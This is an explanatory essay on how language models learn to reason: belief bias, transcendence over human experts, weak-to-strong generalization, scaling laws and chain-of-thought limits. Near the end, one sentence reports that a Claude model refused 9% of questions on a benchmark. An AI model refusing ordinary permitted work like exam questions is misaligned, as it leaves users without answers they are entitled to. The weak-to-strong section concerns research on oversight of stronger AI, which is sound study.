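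The circuit has a serious weakness. Some facts appeared in training but never as part of a conclusion, and even after 2 million steps the network got none of the conclusions that depended on them right. It had stored these facts only in the lower layers, where the second lookup could not reach them. A model that has to combine facts from different authors internally may have the same problem. Comparisons, such as which of two people is older, avoided it because the network looked up both ages at once in the same layers.

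In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues gave the network no values for some entities, only comparisons involving them. The network inferred most of the missing values and answered 99.3% of new questions correctly. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, had the facts in their prompts but never scored above 37.3%. Guessing would give 33.3%.

A later paper, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), reports that networks followed the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking. Grokking and the general circuit each appeared in some networks without the other. These networks shared parameters between layers, unlike the standard transformers that Wang and colleagues mostly used, so the two studies may not conflict. But long training is evidently not a reliable sign that a model has learned the rule.

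Other circuits resemble the version of BERT that Zhang, Li and colleagues built by hand. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a transformer that had learned to find paths through a tree by moving up one level per layer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models look up the stated facts in their middle layers and keep using them in late layers when a problem takes two steps. Since a network has a fixed number of layers, it can take only a limited number of such steps before it has to write out an intermediate result.

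### Belief bias

People use shortcuts too, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, this argument is easy to accept: "All nurses drink water, and some people who drink water wear glasses, so some nurses wear glasses." It is invalid, because the people with glasses might not include any nurses. If "wear glasses" becomes "are toddlers", the form stays the same and the mistake is obvious. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion, like this one) 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

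In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new syllogisms to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5. Both were more accurate when the logic agreed with common knowledge, and the models tended to do worse on the problems that people found difficult.

Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the 3 instead of the 7, although nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. They do much better when the rule is about who is old enough to drink alcohol. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time. The participants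 in this study did no better than chance overall, and the models generally beat them.

A model could learn belief bias from either biased or unbiased writers. People mostly argue for things that are true, so a believable conclusion is some evidence that an argument is sound, just as a large number of rules was evidence that a statement was true. Yang and colleagues suggest that traces of particular words in the model's variables could be another cause.

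By 2025 the best models had almost lost their bias toward believable conclusions on simple syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half with nonsense words such as "blargs". Six models scored above 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. They measured bias as accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on problems where they conflict. The difference was 0.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46.9 for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

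The larger figure probably has little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most of the problems on which logic and belief "agreed" were invalid arguments, and most of those on which they "conflicted" were valid. From their totals, a program that always answered "invalid" would show a difference of about 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing that, recognising only 16% of the valid arguments. The small differences for the top models are more informative, because a model that is almost always right can show little bias of any kind.

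SemEval, an annual series of contests in language processing, avoided this problem in a 2026 task on belief bias. The task's 960 syllogisms were balanced by both validity and believability, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry. Small models still struggled, and *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a strong effect of content on Qwen 3 4B. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score on the main English task by using a program and a language model to extract each argument's form, then looking it up in a list of the 24 valid forms.

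There are only 256 forms of syllogism, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of general reasoning ability, and may not even show that the model understood the arguments. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 judged 255 of 256 syllogisms in ordinary words correctly, but gave a wrong explanation for 16 of those. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) found that training by reward did not make every model follow the rules of modern logic strictly. Still, the best models of 2025 are almost certainly better than most people at judging whether a syllogism is valid.

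Harman considered giving up beliefs an essential part of reasoning, but syllogisms never require it. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety can fly, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on problems of this type and found that nearly all of them were biased toward the original answer. When new information should have changed a "yes" to a "no", GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, made the change only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B showed much less bias when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

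## How a model that imitates people can outperform each of them

A model that learns logic from people's writing picks up some of their mistakes along with their methods, but it can still outperform them. Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, as with the murder mystery, and a model that has read many writers can sometimes combine what it learned from them to reason better than any one of them.

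### Predicting a text and writing one

Writers often record things they could not have predicted. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars without ever finding the law behind its movements. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical model that has read only texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Brahe could look at the sky, but the model has to work out where Mars will be, including when it will seem to move backwards. Training would strengthen any part of the network that came closer to the law of planetary motion.

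In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made the same argument with prime numbers. He imagined a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author only has to multiply, but a model predicting the text has to factor each product, which is much harder. Yudkowsky was answering the claim that a model cannot get smarter than the text it imitates. His example shows that the training task doesn't impose this limit, but it doesn't show how well a real network will learn the task. One commenter replied that there is no reason to think existing designs could ever predict that well. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

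Language models surpassed people at predicting ordinary web text years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in passages from the web and saw the right one after each guess. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. The seven people who each made more than 500 guesses did about as well as the average, so practice hardly helped. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words, so people's unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of it.

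GPT-2 was also better than people at prediction, yet people wrote more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A good predictor may also give a wrong answer when it could produce the right one. If a model predicts that an author will get a sum wrong, it gives the wrong answer a high probability and will probably write it.

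### Pooling scattered errors

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term transcendence, proved that perfect imitation cannot achieve it under certain conditions. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the score for that answer. The average score of an expert or a model $f$ is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

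and a model $\hat f$ transcends its $k$ experts if

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The strictest form of the argument from imitation starts from the assumption that all the experts answer the same questions equally often. A model that predicts their answers perfectly gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. Its score is therefore the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score.

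The proof assumes that the program picks answers exactly as often as the model's probabilities indicate, but developers can change this with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. In the usual method, the program replaces each probability $p(y)$ with

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the probabilities stay the same. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, a temperature of 0.1 raises the leading one to about 90%, and near zero the model always picks it. In effect, the experts vote and the most common answer wins. So a model trained on people who get a sum wrong one time in ten can always get it right, as long as they do not mostly make the same mistake.

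The most common answer can be right even when most of the experts are wrong. Suppose that 100 experts answer a question that has one right answer and 100 equally tempting wrong ones, and that each expert has a 20% chance of being right. About 20 will give the right answer. The other 80 will spread their votes over the 100 wrong answers, and the most popular of these will typically get three or four, so the right answer will almost always get the most votes.

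If 40 of those 80 people share a misconception, their wrong answer wins by 40 votes to 20, and asking more people only makes that result more certain. On a true-or-false question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so people who are right 20% of the time would lose the vote by about 80 to 20.

Abreu and colleagues tested pooling on an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". They created simulated experts, gave each a random selection of true facts and replaced the rest with random errors. Then they trained GPT-2 on paragraphs that the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always picked the most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

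Zhang and colleagues had found the same effect with human chess players. They trained small transformers on games from the website Lichess by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data consisted of moves and results as text, with no board, rules or ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had them play 100 games against each of three reduced levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

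At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At high temperatures, they played no better than the players they learned from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points in the average position, but by much more in a few positions. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and blunder at different moments, so that a vote among them removes the blunders.

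The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random mistakes explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but only part of the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, the moves did vary less in the datasets that included stronger players. But the comparison leaves out most middle-game positions because they occur only once, and three datasets are few to base an explanation on.

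One objection is that this is only averaging. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the middle guess of nearly 800 people at a livestock fair was within 1% of an ox's weight, but this accuracy was not taken as a discovery about oxen. Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. The effect also vanished with the strongest players they tried, and 1500 is slightly below the rating of the weakest Stockfish level in the experiment. If averaging stops working as experts improve, it will not take a model past the best people.

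### Letting the right people answer

Pooling treats everyone's answers equally, but people tend to write more about subjects they know. Suppose the 20 people who know the right answer write about the question three times as often as the 40 who share a misconception. The right answer then appears 60 times and the wrong one 40 times, so the model learns to give the right answer a higher probability. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and they call the removal of scattered errors skill denoising.

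Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. Take two experts, $a$ and $b$, and let $g_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ be their shares of the text about question $x$, which add up to 1. Let $d(x)$ be the score of $a$ on that question minus the score of $b$. The model's score is the average of theirs, weighted by those shares, so its lead over each of them is

$$R(\hat f) - R(f_b) = \mathbb{E}[g_a d], \qquad R(\hat f) - R(f_a) = -\mathbb{E}[g_b d]$$

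To transcend both experts, the model needs both leads to be positive. Adding them gives the condition that Abreu and colleagues prove:

$$\mathbb{E}[(g_a - g_b)\,d] > 0$$

In words, whoever is better on a question should tend to write more about it. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the sum of the two leads can be positive while one of them is negative. Since $g_a = \tfrac12(1 + g_a - g_b)$ and $g_b = \tfrac12(1 - g_a + g_b)$, both leads are positive exactly when

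$$\mathbb{E}[(g_a - g_b)\,d] > |R(f_a) - R(f_b)|$$

The experts' tendency to write about what they know must outweigh the gap between their average scores. The invented scores below show one pair of experts that meets this condition and one that does not. Half the questions are about law and half are about medicine. In each pair, the first expert writes 80% of the text about law and the second writes 80% of the text about medicine.

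| | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Doctor | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Model trained on both | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Professor of medical law | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Medical student | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Model trained on both | 86% | 74% | 80% |

For the lawyer and the doctor, the left side of the condition is 0.30 and the gap is zero, so the model beats both. For the professor and the student, the left side is 0.15, which is positive but smaller than the gap of 0.20. The model does worse than the professor because the student contributes many wrong answers about law and is only slightly better than the professor at medicine.

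In their experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of areas covering 1% or 10% of all facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was almost perfect, and it rose as the experts kept more to what they knew. However, they again drew each expert's errors at random, so the scattering of errors probably helped here too. The experiment doesn't show that selection can overcome a misconception that most writers share.

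On many real subjects, people who know little write a great deal, which is one reason for developers to favour sources they trust.

### Combining what different people know

To produce an answer that nobody gave, a model has to go beyond pooling and selection and combine facts from different people. Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither expert can say who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that learned from both might be able to.

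For this test the researchers used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and experts who made no errors. The training text included the single facts and 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. On questions that combined facts from different experts, the model scored 34% without writing any steps, compared with 20% for always naming the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. When the model could write the intermediate name first, it scored above 60%, though each of the two steps was then a fact that an expert knew.

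According to Abreu and colleagues, a model learns such combinations because this saves storage, much as in the grokking experiments. Their model had 80,000 examples to memorise but only about 54,500 single facts, so combining facts should have taken less storage than memorising the examples, unless combining required a large fixed amount of storage. Yet the model still failed on most questions. It may have had the same weakness as the grokking circuit, which could not use facts stored only in the lower layers for the second lookup.

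Other models have had similar trouble. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a 2024 paper, reports that without writing out the steps, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in later training, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. Newer models do better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-fact questions right and 34% of those that needed three facts. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Some people know all the facts needed, so the scores measure the ability to combine facts, not transcendence.

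These results only partly answer the averaging objection. Selection doesn't necessarily weaken as experts improve, and it can make a model competent in more fields than any one person could master, but on any single question the model can at best match the best-informed writer. Generalization can surpass everyone in the group, but so far these experiments show this only for simple combinations that a person with both experts' notes could work out in seconds. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Claude's bound on the zeta zeros was a harder combination, but it came from a long search, so imitation alone does not explain it.

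### Students that outperform their teachers

In all of these cases the model learns from many experts. A model can also outperform a single teacher whose errors are systematic, provided it already knows something the teacher does not. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on a task with correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger base model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

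$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

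Burns and colleagues explain these gains by what the student learned before it was trained on the teacher's labels. A large model has already learned a lot about ethics or common sense, so the labels mostly have to indicate which task it should do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper, similarly uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%, since the student has already learned some of what the teacher gets wrong.

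The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited labels and enough training, it would copy the teacher exactly and recover nothing, and some students got worse before finishing one pass through the labels. Burns and colleagues countered this by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified mathematical model that the student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the teacher's bias. A teacher's systematic errors thus have much the same effect as a misconception shared by many writers.

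Later researchers have closed most of the gap on some tasks by choosing labels more carefully. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether a label was right, and kept only the labels it rated highest. On competition mathematics, training on these labels raised a student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, although the teacher solved only 4.3% of the test problems. Training on correct answers raised it to 27.4%. But randomly chosen labels from the same teacher raised it to 26.0%, which suggests that most of the gain came from abilities the student already had. The method also needs correct answers from a related dataset to train the network.

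Good results on small models may not carry over to large ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude agents search for better training methods. The agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap in predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers, compared with 23% for the best method the researchers had tuned themselves. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

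In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the student had also been trained on text by people who were good at these tasks. It outperformed its teacher, but not necessarily those people. Burns and colleagues warn that this training may have made the student's abilities artificially easy to elicit, and that abilities not found in human text could be harder to elicit.

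## What larger models and more data add

The students that outperformed their teachers relied mostly on what they had already learned from text. How much a network learns from text depends on its size and the amount of text it is trained on, and developers have greatly increased both. According to Bowman, OpenAI's GPT-3 hardly differed in design from the original GPT, but took about 20,000 times as much computation to train. The original could do simple labelling tasks but could not generally write coherent text, whereas GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks.

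### The scaling law

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, the average of −log P over a text's tokens, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that the loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the computation lowers it by about 11%. With enough computation, that formula would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly.

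Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which would know the true probability of every next token. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss because a network with $N$ parameters falls short of that ideal even when perfectly trained. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss because training uses a limited sample of text and makes a limited number of adjustments.

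The constants are fitted to experimental results, and the first published values were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the error worse. Their corrected values are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

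The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and to hypothetical larger versions.

| | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.9290 |
| Ten times the tokens | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.9311 |
| Ten times both | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

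Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times as much computation. This lowers the loss by only 4.4%, but that closes more than half the gap to the lowest achievable loss. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and an ideal predictor would reach 16.2%. These small gains multiply across tokens, so over a 100-token passage the larger model would typically give the actual text a probability about 6,000 times as high as the smaller model would.

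A small difference in loss can also go with a large difference in test scores. DeepMind trained an earlier model, Gopher, with the same amount of computation as Chinchilla but four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the text. By the corrected formula, their losses differ by only about 0.03. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

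The formula is less reliable far outside the range of the experiments. It assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the network. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that extra text lowers the loss more in larger networks, and they allowed for this by raising the sum of the formula's two terms to a power. This change cut the average error in the predicted loss from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own largest runs, but hardly helped on another group's largest runs. An error of 5% is larger than the whole gain shown in the table for a network ten times larger trained on ten times as much text.

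### What the floor means

The floor depends on how unpredictable the text is, not on how well people reason. If a novel says "She opened the letter from", many names could come next, and even an ideal predictor could not be sure which. Hoffmann and colleagues identify $E$ with this unpredictability, the "entropy of natural text". Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products followed by their prime factors. The factors add nothing to the true floor, because each product determines them, but a model would have to factor numbers better than anyone can to reach that floor. People are also far from the floor on ordinary text, which they predict much less accurately than GPT-3 does. But getting close to the floor does not guarantee good answers, because a model also lowers its loss by predicting people's mistakes more precisely.

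The fitted value of $E$ is also an estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69, and Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82. If none of the models in the experiments could factor large numbers at all, the factors would be as unpredictable to them as the names in the novel, and the fitted floor would probably include the loss on those factors. The true floor may therefore be lower than the fitted value, and some of the difference may be loss that only very difficult reasoning could remove.

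### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which require no difficult reasoning. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a hard deduction, and that a model raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its loss falls by only 0.0045, about a twentieth of the reduction in the table from increasing both model size and data tenfold. The model could lower its loss by the same 0.0045 by predicting punctuation slightly better.

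This is one reason developers can forecast the loss but not what a model will be able to do. OpenAI predicted an overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1% of its resources. Bowman nevertheless describes a laboratory that trains a larger model as "buying a mystery box". On the 202 tasks of a benchmark called BIG-Bench, performance generally rose with scale, but on individual tasks it could rise gradually, jump, stay level or get worse. Often a model consistently failed a task, but another trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale did well on it.

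Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a problem has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves it 0.6% of the time. At 80% per step, the model solves it 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Accuracy per step improves smoothly, but scores on a test that checks only the final answer stay near zero and then rise sharply.

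This objection makes the jumps less mysterious, but they still matter. A proof that is 80% correct is useless to someone who needs a correct one, so the leap in usefulness is real. Researchers may be able to predict it by measuring the individual steps, but they have to know which steps to measure, and they can't learn that from the general loss.

### The supply of human text

The law also implies that larger networks need more text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

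When the text runs out depends on how developers use it. Many train a smaller network on more text than the amount recommended under the law, because a smaller network is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the text would last until 2027 if developers used five times the recommended amount, but only until 2025 if they used a hundred times. In 2022 they had forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024. They changed this to a later date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and papers, and that models can usefully train on the same text more than once.

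*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that gains from repeating training data diminish at about four passes. New web pages are also an imperfect source, because language models wrote some of them. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) excludes every page dated 2023 or later to limit this problem. Developers can also generate training text deliberately, and Genewein and colleagues point to simulations as a source that grows with computing power.

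By the corrected formula, little removable loss would remain by the time text ran out. A network of unlimited size trained on 300 trillion tokens would have a loss only about 0.01 above the floor, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla, though this extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Even 0.01 could contain a great deal of reasoning, as the example of the hard deductions shows. Records of the best experts' reasoning are a tiny part of the 300 trillion tokens, so a model may run short of such records long before it runs short of text.

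### How laboratories divide their computing power

Developers now spend much of their computing power on work other than text training. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, generated data, unreleased models and other research. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

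In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and answering users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took about a tenth of the R&D half, they used about a twentieth of the total.

Those final runs include both text training and reward training, and companies rarely publish the split. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on reward training as generally small compared with text training. But Cursor, which makes coding tools, has since disclosed that it used more computation to train its Composer 1.5 model after the text stage than during it, according to Digital Applied (2026).

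*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a single scaling law to pretraining on text and reward training. As the total compute budget grew, the best share for reward training rose, while the best amount of text stayed close to what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. But the largest simulated budget was 10²¹ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 500,000 times as many.

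Reward training also yields less information per unit of computation than training on text, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A model training on text learns from every token, whereas a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the answer. In response to related arguments, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says that data on scaling reward training are thin, and that such training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

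### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, have risen quickly while developers changed all of this at once. The benchmark has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge in many fields. Its makers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains the low early scores. Long Phan and colleagues, who introduced it in early 2025, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

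| Date | Model | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Best model tested | No | 8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | No | 56.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | 64.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | 74.2% |

The April figures come from a web summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. They show that web search, code execution and the other tools added about eight points without any change to the network. Most of the rise must have other causes, since the score without tools was already 56.8%.

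Model size can't explain all of the remaining rise. The later models also had far more reward training and write long chains of thought before they answer. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models, but Fable 5.2 scored 8.6 points higher than Fable 5.1 and cost a fifth less per token. Prices are a poor guide to size, but a much larger network would normally cost more to run.

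Safeguards also affect the scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in one independent test despite refusing 9% of the questions.

The scores are better evidence of breadth than of surpassing the best experts. Hardly anyone could answer most of these questions, but the person who wrote each one knew the answer. A model with a perfect score would match all the question writers combined, which no single person could do, but the score wouldn't show that the model could outdo any of them in their own field.

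### Whether scale alone could surpass the best experts

The case for scale starts with the training task, which rewards inferences that no writer made and does not cap performance at human ability. Loss has also fallen steadily as models have been trained with more computation. The trend OpenAI published for GPT-4 covers a ten-billion-fold range of computation. People who doubted further gains have often been wrong. In a 2021 contest that Bowman describes, forecasters with a cash incentive predicted scores on two tasks for each of the next four years. The scores after one year were well above their forecasts for 2024.

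However, each further gain takes more computation. Epoch AI has found that training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the table's last row would take almost three years. Even if the loss kept falling, the model would mostly learn to predict ordinary writers, because the rare passages that require the best experts' reasoning would barely affect the average loss. In a 2022 survey that Bowman cites, 51% of language researchers thought that some important problems would require structure designed by experts.

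GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, is the closest thing to a direct test. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI then used less computation for GPT-5's text training than for GPT-4.5's, and some commentators declared that scaling had stopped working. But one disappointing model could also reflect problems with how OpenAI trained it. SemiAnalysis reports that the company has since fixed its problems with text training and can scale it up again.

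The two sides disagree mainly about whether a network of affordable size would learn the rare, difficult inferences in its training text or keep lowering its loss in easier ways. The scaling law cannot settle this because it predicts only total loss. So far, the evidence supports the view that scale gives a model broad knowledge and more reliable reasoning steps, but nobody has shown that it makes a base model better than the best specialists at their own problems. More reliable steps still help a model that can write out many of them, since a 20-step argument succeeds 36% of the time at 95% accuracy per step and 82% of the time at 99%.

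## What reasoning in written steps adds

A network that has to answer immediately can take only a limited number of steps, however reliable they are. Theorists have worked out how strict this limit is and how much a chain of thought can raise it.

### What a network can compute in one pass

A transformer processes all the tokens of a question in parallel, one layer after another. A longer question requires more calculations in each layer, but no more layers. A network with 80 layers does 80 rounds of processing before it produces the first token of the answer, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand.

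To find out what such a network cannot do, theorists compare it with a circuit of threshold gates. Each gate takes inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Adding, multiplying and sorting are in TC⁰. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰ if their internal numbers have roughly as many digits as it takes to write down the length of the question. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

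Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone rearranges them by following a list of instructions, such as "swap the second and fourth cups". Each instruction is a permutation of five objects, and the problem is to work out the final order. Applying a thousand instructions one at a time takes a thousand steps. Merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, all at the same time, is faster. Eight instructions become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds, and a thousand instructions take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the list. Nobody has found a way to work out the order in a fixed number of rounds for lists of any length without an astronomical number of logic gates.

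This limit explains little about short lists. If each layer could do one round of merging, 80 layers could handle 2⁸⁰ instructions, far more than any text contains. But the network would have to learn the merging method in training, and many problems have no known method like it. For example, nobody knows a general way to get the result of a program's first thousand steps much faster than by running them in order.

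### What writing the steps changes

A model that writes down the order of the cups after every instruction only has to find the last order in the text and apply the next instruction, without merging anything. This takes the same few layers however long the list is. A thousand instructions then lead to at least a thousand passes through the network, each building on the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) uses this problem as a test, with the partial results as the chain of thought. It also proves that a transformer can imitate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens.

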